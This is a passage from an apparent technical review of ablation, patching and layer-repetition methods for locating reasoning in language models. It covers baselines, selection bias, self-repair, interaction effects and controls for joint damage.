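The answers in each column should have the same number of tokens, and one wrong token should make either answer wrong. The intact model should also do about equally well on both tasks. If damaging the layer lowers both 20-step scores by the same amount, length is enough to explain the drop. If the damage lowers both reasoning scores and neither copying score, the layer does something needed for applying rules but not for copying.

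Researchers can also stop errors from building up by giving the damaged model a correct solution up to a certain step and scoring only the next step. He et al. used a similar setup to compare internal states, altering one layer at a time and always giving the model text written by its intact version. Any limit on answer length should be high, because cutting answers short can reverse which layers seem to matter.

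Shrestha and colleagues made part of this comparison by giving Qwen2.5-7B the same small sums in two formats, scoring only the next token in one and a free-form written answer in the other. Removing seven layers reduced accuracy from 96% to 37% with a single token and from 80% to 22% with a written answer. The drops are almost equal, so answer length can't be the main reason the model got worse at arithmetic. In another one-token test, the model had to supply the missing closing bracket in a line of code, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 40%.

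### Zeros, averages and noise

Researchers can damage a component by setting its output to zero, replacing it with an average over many texts or with the output from another text (resampling), or adding noise. Each method can give later layers a state that did not occur in training, and their response to it may account for some of the resulting damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zeroing typically produces such states unless the model was trained to handle missing layers.

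An average can also be unlike any real output. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. The average of ten digits evenly spaced around a circle is its centre, where no digit lies. Resampling avoids this problem because every replacement is a real output, but that output may not fit with the rest of the model's state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. Suppose all normal states lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the normal range. Such a state can be harmless, but Liu and Chen found that its distance from normal is a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

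Whether a unit's output is replaced with zero or with its average matters in some models and hardly at all in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most closely linked to each of several grammatical patterns. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, the effects of the two methods correlated at about 0.99, because the average output was already close to zero. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. With averages, disabling the chosen units lowered performance by 7.9% and disabling random units lowered it by 5.8%, so most of the damage depended little on which units were chosen.

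Neither zeroing parts of a network nor replacing them with averages is always more damaging. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to perform well when the researchers zeroed the rest of the model than when they used averages. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using averages.

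Replacing a state can also correct an answer for the wrong reason. Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, added misleading text to GSM8K problems and kept those that the model then got wrong. While the model generated the first token of its answer, Tai replaced the state at one layer with the state from the original problem. With one type of misleading text, this corrected 38% of 60 answers in Llama3-8B. Replacing the state with random noise of a similar size corrected 47%, and replacing it with zeros corrected 33%. The original state may have worked only because it disrupted the wrong answer.

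With another type of misleading text, the original state corrected 63% of 30 answers, compared with 23% for noise and 37% for zeros, so its content did matter. An ordinary patching sweep, which uses only the original state, would have made a layer look promising in both cases. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the sweep with another kind of damage and with random components. If a layer stands out only when they set it to zero, the result may reflect the effect of inserting zeros more than the layer's normal role.

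### Lost fluency, lost format and lost reasoning

Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply lowered its GSM8K score, by more than 50 points in the worst case. The pattern was similar with one worked example in the prompt and with four. They then disabled the 32 attention heads in layer 35 one at a time. Disabling a single head lowered the score by about 60 points in a few cases, but had little or no effect in most. Song and colleagues conclude that a small number of "reasoning heads" dominate in this layer.

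Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, counting from 0. No later layer can correct its output before the model chooses a token, so damage there could ruin any kind of writing. To show that these heads are specific to reasoning, researchers would have to disable them while the model writes something equally long that requires no reasoning. The result also didn't carry over to a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Song and colleagues tested three of that model's layers, and disabling the most important heads in each lowered the score by only about 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points.

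Reading the wrong answers can help separate these problems. After removing eight attention sublayers from Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues asked it how many clips Natalia sold in two months. The model began "Let's denote the number of clips" and then produced a long string of meaningless characters. It had lost the ability to write, so we can't infer anything about its reasoning from its failure on this problem.

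Shrestha and colleagues made a larger comparison. They took 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen2.5-7B and 100 from a version that they had retrained after removing seven layers. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the errors:

| Type of error | Intact | Damaged and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 67 | 66 |
| Calculation only | 14 | 23 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Format or answer extraction | 18 | 6 |

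The intact model got 10.6% of the problems wrong, and the damaged model got 70.6% wrong. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize that calculation errors made up a larger share of the damaged model's failures, but logic errors also became more common. Multiplying these error rates by the shares in the table shows that errors of logic alone rose from about 7% to 47% of all problems, while errors of calculation alone rose from 1.5% to 16%. So the damage affected how the model set up and solved problems as well as its arithmetic, at least when seven layers were missing. The figures are approximate because the samples are small and the sorting depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished logic errors from calculation errors.

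Format errors roughly doubled, from 2% to 4% of all problems, but fell as a share of failures. They explain little of the total loss of accuracy here. They could matter more in studies that accept only one exact answer format and don't retrain the damaged model.

### Picking the best layer

A sweep tests many layers, and the largest effect it finds is often partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 48% no matter which of 32 layers is removed. With 100 problems per test, random error is typically about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 results would average around 58%, which looks like a 10-point improvement. This selection bias arises because researchers use the same data to choose a layer and to measure its effect.

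*When Less is More* reports that removing layer 28 from Llama-3.1-8B raised its GSM8K accuracy from 48% to 59%. The test used only 100 problems, and the reported 95% confidence interval for the change, about −3 to +25 points, doesn't account for choosing the best of 32 layers. Removing most of the other layers clearly lowered accuracy, so only layers 22 to 29 were realistic candidates for the best result. Even if removing each of these eight layers had no effect, we would expect the highest of the eight scores to be about 55% by chance.

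According to the write-up, the effect is probably real because removing six of these eight layers raised accuracy. But these results all share one baseline, so an unluckily low baseline score would make them all look better. Their average accuracy was 50%, only 2 points above the baseline. The scoring also required an exact match, so removing layer 28 might have improved the format of the answers instead of the reasoning.

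Large drops are more reliable. Outside the first two layers and the last, removing layer 13, 15 or 18 lowered the score the most, by 37 or 38 points. Nepal and colleagues also found layers 15 and 18 critical in this model.

Choosing the layer on one set of data and measuring it on another would remove the bias. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, choosing the best layer on the test data inflated its score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed better than the model's output but turned out worse when the researchers chose the layer on separate data.

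When there is too little data to split, researchers can correct for the number of layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, randomly flips the signs of the measured effects, with the same flips at all 32 layers, and records the strongest result at any layer. Repeating this many times shows how strong the best layer would look if no layer had a real effect. In three cases, the layer with the largest average effect failed this test, while a layer with a smaller but steadier effect passed.

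Tai used a split-half check to compare single layers with broader bands. Tai repeatedly split the problems at random into two halves and used the first half to define the band as every layer whose replacement corrected at least 30% of the wrong answers. Tai then compared layers inside and outside the band on the second half, and checked whether both halves had the same best layer.

| Condition | Advantage of the band on the second half | Splits with the same best layer |
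|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first type of misleading text | 32.6 points | 33.3% |
| Llama3-8B, first type | 17.7 points | 49.3% |
| Llama3-8B, second type | 45.1 points | 0.0% |

Across the six conditions Tai tested, the two halves had the same best layer in only 0% to 52% of splits. The check is somewhat too strict because both halves come from one fixed set of problems. If two layers correct the same number of answers overall, the layer that corrects more in one half must correct fewer in the other. Still, other results suggest that the exact peak is unstable. In the first condition in the table, the best layer was 26 when Tai stored the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format and 20 in a more precise format. Replacing the state at layer 26 corrected 60% of 30 answers in an early test, 47% of 100 in a larger one and only 5% of 20 in another.

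The bands are more stable partly because they are so wide. In that condition, the band found with all the problems ran from layer 10 to layer 27, the model's last layer. In the third condition, it ran from layer 12 to layer 31, also the last layer. These results place the sensitive region in roughly the upper two thirds of each model but don't single out a layer within it.

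## Compensation, redundancy and the effect of joint damage

When researchers remove a single layer, the remaining layers can compensate, so performance may drop only slightly even if the removed layer is normally important.

### Causes that back each other up

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. Removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered, because the bottle would still break. The same would happen with two components that can each produce the answer alone.

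In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's has nothing left to hit. This is called preemption. Billy's rock is like a backup head that does little until another head fails. Removing the backup from an intact model has no effect, so a researcher can find it only by first removing the head it backs up.

Researchers can look for preempted components by removing the ones they already know about and searching again, but with overdetermination they have no known components to start from. In 2024, Mueller knew of documented backups in language models but of no clear case of overdetermination. When several components support the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

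### How later layers offset a loss

Google DeepMind researchers measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. In *The Hydra Effect*, they gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's attention or MLP output with its output on other prompts. They compared two numbers:

- The direct effect is what a component's own output adds to the score of the predicted token.
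- The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the output and let all later layers respond.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers. On one prompt, replacing the attention output of layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to add more to the right token. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top token also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

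The response was also regular, and at layer 23 of 32 it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. On average, it offset only part of the loss, so a sweep would still detect these layers but underestimate their contribution. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so the response can't come from practice at coping with missing parts.

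*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the final score. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

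Many attention heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. For other heads, the direct effect hardly predicted what happened when the researchers replaced the head's output.

Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP. Before the output step, a rescaling operation called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that supports the right token often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. With r as the old divisor over the new one, and no other response,

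change in score = (r − 1) · original score + r · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the missing head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They measured this only on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, capped each value between 0% and 100%, and advise readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. The figure also depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head, replacing its output with zeros shortened the residual stream on all of these tokens, while replacing it with outputs from other text did so on 91%.

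Rescaling enlarges the scores of wrong tokens too. If the runner-up in the example has a score of 8, the correct token's lead of 2 grows by only 0.04. A study that measures the lead of one answer over another should therefore find much less repair from LayerNorm than one that measures a single token's score.

MLP neurons account for more of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed a head in the second-to-last layer and found that a single neuron in the final MLP often offset 10% or more of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Many of them normally lower the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was removed, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla did.

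Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of gradual refinement. If each layer adds whatever the prediction still lacks, a later layer will supply some of what an earlier one failed to add. As evidence, they took the input to the Name Mover heads of GPT-2 small and fed it to the backup heads in later layers, which then copied the name too. But they note that the heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have such backups, so gradual refinement can't describe every part of a model.

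### Dormant backups or constant counterweights

In a later study, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that backup components switch on when another component fails. They point out that deleting a component tests only one strength of damage, so they varied the strength to distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

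Their task was to judge statements true or false, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the difference between the two verdicts. They then set these neurons to a dose λ, where +1 is the normal state, 0 is halfway between the states for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the state for the opposite version. For another component further up the stack, they fitted a straight line:

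contribution to the right verdict = own + γ · λ

A hypothetical component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model (λ = 1), which works against the right verdict, and +1 when the main neuron's signal is gone (λ = 0). A researcher who compared only these two values would report a repair of 2 and might think that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout. A true backup's contribution would stay flat at first and rise only after the damage reached some threshold.

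Of 81 components that could respond, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, which predicted the contributions at two other doses reasonably well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. They had chosen components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes is weak evidence about models in general. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Part of the difference from Rushing and Nanda's 30% may come from the measure, because Ahmad and colleagues scored how far one verdict led the other.

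A single-component sweep can detect a counterweight that opposes the right answer, because removing it from an intact model should improve the score. Removing a dormant backup leaves the score unchanged, so the sweep misses it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the backups in GPT-2 small as dormant. On the indirect object task, the model normally prefers the right name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three Name Mover heads reduced this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. The mechanism remains disputed, but in either case removing only the Name Movers makes them look less important than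 they are.

Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a paper on compressing models, removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in Pythia-410M, one after another. The response from other heads grew with each removal. Part of this response came from heads that normally lower the score of a token the model is about to copy, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped lowering it. Once these heads can compensate no further, additional removals should do more damage than the earlier ones did.

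### Measuring an interaction

Researchers can put a number on this kind of dependence by damaging two parts separately and then together:

interaction = joint loss − sum of the single losses

Suppose removing layer A lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing layer B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 50. The interaction is 50 − (2 + 3) = 45 points. (This is the quantity T that Kadu and colleagues proposed for patching, with the opposite sign.)

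We can divide the 50 points between the layers using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. This is a layer's average contribution over every order in which we could remove the layers.

| Order of removal | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 48 |
| B, then A | 47 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 24.5 | 25.5 |

The two values add up to the joint loss of 50. With two components, each component's value is its own single loss plus half the interaction, so A's value is 2 + 22.5 = 24.5.

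A single-layer sweep gives only the individual losses, 2 and 3. A second model could have the same individual losses and a joint loss of 5, which would mean that its layers don't interact, yet its sweep would be identical. Gong and colleagues prove a more general version of this. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity in the intact model, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect, so no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them.

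Shapley values also lose information. Suppose A and B form a chain in which both are necessary, so removing either layer, or both, lowers the score by 50 points. The interaction is then 50 − 100 = −50, and each layer has a Shapley value of 25. These values are almost the same as in the first case, where either layer could nearly replace the other, even though neither can do so here. Researchers therefore need to report the single losses and the interaction as well.

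The interaction also depends on the measure. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above the alternative, and two heads each contribute 2 points to that margin. Removing either head leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. Only the joint removal lowers accuracy, but the interaction in the margin is zero because the joint loss of 4 is the sum of the individual losses. A large interaction in accuracy can therefore arise without any backup, when additive effects push the margin past a threshold. Measuring the margin as well would separate the two explanations.

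Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice. A model with 32 layers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of layers. At one minute per benchmark run, testing them all would take more than 8,000 years. For a model with 1,024 attention heads, the number of sets of heads has 309 digits.

Testing every pair of layers is feasible, since 32 layers form only 496 pairs, but it can miss larger groups. If any one of three layers is enough for a task, performance drops only when all three are removed. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, but such a search has no basis for choosing the components if the first two removals have no effect.

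Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed by starting from a group of components that researchers already suspect. They remove each other component from the intact model and measure the damage, then repeat the measurement with the suspected group already removed. This takes two runs per candidate, plus two shared reference runs. The change in a candidate's effect on the output scores between the two conditions equals the sum of all its interactions with the group, whether they involve two components or many.

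Researchers removed the Name Movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. In eight other models, adding heads chosen by this ranking also produced better circuits than adding random heads. The method only works once researchers have a first group of heads to remove.

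### The synergistic core

Some researchers instead look for a large group of components that work together and then damage the whole group. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used a method from neuroscience to rank every attention head by the kind of information it shares with other heads.

The researchers gave models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to simple sums and descriptions of imaginary cities, and recorded the size of each head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they estimated how the two output sizes at one token predicted those at the next. They separated this shared information into redundant information, which is available from either head alone, and synergistic information, which is available only from both, just as you need to see two coins to know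 whether they match. They ranked each head by how synergistic its pairings were compared with how redundant they were.

In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers and the most redundant ones were in the early and late layers. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which are separate MLPs, showed the same pattern. The model uses only some of them for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so it isn't simply a product of the architecture.

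The researchers then disabled heads or experts cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. They always fed the damaged model the intact model's text, so errors couldn't build up. Predictions changed more than in five runs that disabled components in random order. This test used open-ended prompts and didn't score answers, so it shows that the chosen components matter for the model's output in general.

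In a second test, on the MATH set of competition problems, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant 25%, or a random selection. Accuracy fell by far the most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

These results show that the ranking finds heads that matter a lot for mathematics. However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't report what happens when each head is damaged alone, so the top quarter could contain many heads that matter only together, or a few that matter individually. Informational synergy doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it describes how the sizes of two heads' outputs vary together, not how much performance falls when both heads are damaged.

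The random control also may not rule out an effect of depth, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads were presumably drawn from all layers. Noise in random middle-layer heads might do just as much damage. The researchers didn't score a non-mathematical task under the same noise, so the drop on MATH could come from a general loss of ability to write.

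A training experiment gives some independent support. The researchers used reinforcement learning to update only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per condition. Updating the synergistic half raised MATH accuracy more than updating a random half or the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. So the synergistic heads are a good target for reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that the existing model reasons there.

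### Heads that combine information

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to GSM8K. They call a head composition-oriented if its pairings are mainly synergistic and preservation-oriented if its pairings are mainly redundant. In Qwen3-8B, composition-oriented heads were again most common in the middle layers. The ranking used solutions to only ten problems.

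The main addition is a test of what the middle layers represent. The researchers wrote sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as ABBA, using two sets of words with no overlap. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern. If a layer represents the pattern and not the words, its states for the two sequences should have something in common. They made three measurements at each layer:

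- They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states while the model solved GSM8K problems. This is the number of independent directions in which nearby states vary. A crumpled sheet of paper fills a three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two.
- They checked whether patterns that produced similar states with one set of words also did so with the other.
- They trained a probe to identify the pattern from what a layer adds to the residual stream, using one set of words, and tested it on the other. A second probe tried to identify the last visible word.

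In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, intrinsic dimension fell, the two sets of words produced more similar arrangements of states, and the probe recognized the pattern more accurately. The last word became harder to recover from the layers' additions. These results fit the view that the middle layers turn particular words into more general relations. They don't show that the composition-oriented heads do this, since the two findings are linked only by occurring at similar depths.

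To test the heads directly, Zhang and colleagues disabled progressively more of them in Gemma3-12B and measured GSM8K accuracy. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the composition-oriented heads, more slowly in random order and slowest when they started with the preservation-oriented heads. They excluded the first and last layers, so the well-known fragility of those layers does not explain the result. They report the same trend in four other models.

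They skipped single layers and judged the effect by how much later layers' additions changed, rather than by accuracy. Skipping a middle layer generally caused the largest changes. They didn't measure accuracy with one head disabled at a time.

Such internal changes don't have to affect the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks a boulder rolling down a mountain and survives. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking causes the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, skipping a layer can change a later layer a lot without changing the final answer, so Zhang and colleagues' layer results can't replace the missing accuracy measurements. The researchers also acknowledge that analyzing pairs may miss interactions among larger groups.

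The composition-oriented heads followed a less clear pattern in other models. They were in early to middle layers in Qwen3-4B, alternated with preservation-oriented heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and were spread over a wide range of layers in Gemma3-12B. The researchers call all of these an interior stage, but that term is loose enough to fit many different distributions.

### A Shapley estimate based on attention patterns

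Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, assigned an approximate Shapley value to each head in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 22 layers of 32 heads. The highest values were in layers 8 to 16, which looks like further support for a core in the middle layers.

However, these values don't measure lost performance. For 500 GSM8K examples, Bouchaffra recorded which token each head attended to most. The score of a head is the entropy of these choices, which is higher when they vary more, plus half of the information that the head shares with each other head in its layer:

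score(i) = H(i) + ½ · sum of I(i, j) over the other heads j

An exact calculation would need every combination of heads in a layer, and even the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer have 4,096 combinations, so Bouchaffra stopped at pairs. The score also compares heads only within a layer, so it can't detect backups in other layers.

The plus sign is a more serious problem because it raises a head's score for duplicating another head, although duplication makes a head easier to replace. Bouchaffra's general formula for the interaction of a pair gives the joint entropy minus the two single entropies, which is −I(i, j), but the paper uses +I(i, j) for pairs. If two heads always make identical choices, each with an entropy of 3 bits, their joint entropy is also 3 bits, so their true Shapley values would be 1.5 each and would add up to 3. The formula above gives each head 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, for a total of 9.

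Bouchaffra did not damage any heads in TinyLlama, alone or together, so the result for layers 8 to 16 is not evidence about which heads the model needs. In GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity on GSM8K text from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when random heads were removed. The score therefore seems somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and perplexity on the text of math problems is a weak measure of the ability to solve them.

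### One type of module at every depth

All the studies so far examine which layers reasoning depends on. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, propose that it depends mainly on one component found in every layer, the output projection. This matrix combines the results of a layer's attention heads before the layer adds them to the residual stream. If they are right, reasoning is localized in one type of component but distributed across layers.

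Researchers compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason using solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this training changed the output projections at least twice as much as any other type of module. A large change in weights suggests where training acted, but smaller changes elsewhere could matter more.

Shao and Wu provide more direct evidence by copying only the output projections from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters into the ordinary model it came from. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the ordinary model solved two, the hybrid six and the reasoning model seven. When they copied the MLPs or the other attention matrices instead, the resulting model solved none. A gain of four problems out of 30 is suggestive at best, and the transplant did not notably improve models with 7 billion parameters. Shao and Wu suspect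 that the transplanted parts no longer fitted the rest of the larger model.

They therefore turned to training for larger models. They trained chosen parts of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions and kept the normalization parameters trainable in every version.

| Parts trained, besides normalization | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
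| Embeddings and output matrix | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same plus output projections | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same plus all attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Whole model | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output projections was enough for most of the gain in mathematics, though not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The experiment lacks a version that trains the MLPs or another attention matrix without the output projections. If that version did equally well, the output projections would be one of several suitable places to train.

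Shao and Wu also damaged one type of module at a time in Qwen2.5-32B, across layers 5 to 30 simultaneously. The model still gave a sensible reply in conversation when they set the output projections to zero, but it produced nonsense when they zeroed the query or key matrices, which determine where each head attends. They conjecture that the output projections mainly serve reasoning and the other modules mainly serve conversation.

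The mathematics of attention undermines this conclusion. Setting a layer's output projection to zero removes its entire attention output, so its query and key matrices no longer have any effect. If the model can still converse after this is done in layers 5 to 30, it doesn't need those layers' query and key matrices for conversation. If only the query matrix is set to zero, and its bias is zero too, every token gets equal attention and the layer adds a meaningless average to the residual stream. The nonsense the model then produces probably shows that a bad attention output does more harm than none.

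Shao and Wu judged the damaged models only on conversation. Under their hypothesis, a model without these output projections shouldn't be able to solve math problems, but they didn't test this. They also didn't damage the output projection of one layer at a time, so their results can't show whether the effect comes from a few layers or all of them.

### Controls for joint damage

A group of components can be detected only through joint damage if damaging each member alone has little effect but damaging them together reduces performance by much more than the sum of the individual losses. The table shows which studies compared the joint loss with that sum.

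| Study | Joint damage | Members also tested alone | Task scored under joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Name Movers and backups in GPT-2 small | Yes | Choosing a name |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Noise in 25% of heads | No | MATH |
| Zhang and colleagues | Growing sets of heads | No (single layers only, by internal changes) | GSM8K |
| Bouchaffra | None in TinyLlama, up to 20% of heads in GPT-2 | No | Predicting GSM8K text |
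| Shao and Wu | One type of module in 26 layers | No | Conversation |

Only the study of GPT-2 small supports the claim, and its task, choosing a name, requires little reasoning. For arithmetic, the closest evidence comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who found that disabling the neurons for several patterns did much more damage than disabling those for one. Nguyen and colleagues' results on deduction heads don't support the claim, because in most models disabling one group of heads did nearly as much damage as disabling all three.

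Joint damage can overstate the importance of the damaged layers, which is the opposite weakness to that of a single-layer sweep. Enough damage will break any ability, so a collapse is unsurprising after researchers disturb a quarter of a model. They need to show that the same amount of damage elsewhere does less harm.

The simplest control is to compare the chosen set with many random sets of the same size. If the chosen set were no different from the random ones, it would still do more damage than every one of five random sets one time in six. With 19 random sets, that chance falls to one in 20. The size of the gap also matters, but a few random sets give a poor estimate of how much the damage varies between them.

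Removing the same number of heads may not disturb the model equally, since some heads have much larger outputs than others. As a stricter control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, loss of performance and change in the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the known backups, and the resulting ranking was somewhat worse than chance. The original result therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was damaged.

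Researchers should also increase the damage in steps and plot a dose curve for each of several tasks. Suppose mathematics collapses when 5% of heads are removed, while factual recall holds up until 20% are. Testing at 10% would show a clear difference, but at 25% both abilities would be gone. Shao and Wu had this problem when damaging a wider range of layers made every version of the model write nonsense, so they chose layers 5 to 30. Small doses can also mislead, as in Bouchaffra's GPT-2 test, where removing random heads sometimes did less harm than removing the lowest-scoring ones until about 12% were gone.

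As in single-layer sweeps, one of these tasks should require equally long answers but no reasoning. Urbina-Rodriguez et al. and Zhang et al. both used random controls and several levels of damage, but neither scored such a task under the same damage.

Even with all these controls, heads still need to be tested one at a time to distinguish redundancy from dependence on a single head. If ten heads back each other up and any one of them is enough, a random 25% of the model's heads would include all ten only about once in a million draws. Random damage would therefore look harmless, while damaging a set that contains all ten would sharply reduce accuracy. But a chosen set could have the same effect because it contains one indispensable head, such as an early head whose loss alone ruins GSM8K accuracy.

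Researchers can distinguish these cases by restoring heads one at a time. If one head is indispensable, accuracy recovers only when they restore that head. If the ten heads are interchangeable, restoring any one is enough. If the model needs several at once, restoring a single head won't help, and accuracy will recover only as they restore more of the group.

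## Repeating layers instead of removing them

Removing a layer shows whether a model can do without it. Researchers can also run some layers twice without changing any weights. If a block of layers carries out a reasoning step, a second run might improve the model's answers.

### Running a block twice

Suppose a model has 64 layers, numbered 0 to 63, and an experimenter wants to repeat layers 24 to 34. The model runs layers 0 to 34 as usual, then jumps back to layer 24 and continues to the end, so each token passes through 75 layers. A full sweep repeats every possible block of consecutive layers, one block at a time, for a total of 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 blocks.

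If x is the state that enters the block and F(x) is what the block adds to it, one pass produces x + F(x). Two passes produce

x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))

The second pass works on a state that already contains the results of the first. The block never received such input in training, so the second pass could refine the result, barely change it or make it worse.

David Noel Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) describes applying this method to Qwen2-72B in mid-2024. Ng used a few hard math questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, to search for the best block to repeat. The model with seven middle layers repeated took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on six benchmarks. The search used none of those benchmarks, so peak selection can't explain the result, although a high rank also depends on how good the original model was.

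Ng, writing as dnhkng (2026), summarized the sweep in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*. Repeating a single layer did nothing, repeating a block of about seven improved the model, and repeating too many made it worse. Ng concludes that training creates "circuits" that work only as a whole. Unlike patching studies, Ng uses "circuit" to mean a block of consecutive layers.

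### Three stages in Qwen3.5-27B

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) repeated the experiment on a newer model with 64 layers. To see what the middle layers represent, Ng gave the model a scientific sentence and a poetic one, each in English and Chinese, and compared the states at every layer. Translations of the same sentence had an average cosine similarity of 0.920, versus 0.882 for different sentences in the same language.

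Ng then subtracted the average of the four states at each layer and saw three stages. The states depended most on language in layers 0 to 5 and most on meaning from about layer 10 to layer 50, then became specific to a language again from about layer 55. Ng calls these stages encoding, reasoning and decoding. The blocks worth repeating were in the middle stage. Ng's explanation is that the layers there share a common format, so a middle block can take its own output as input, while an encoding or decoding block can't.

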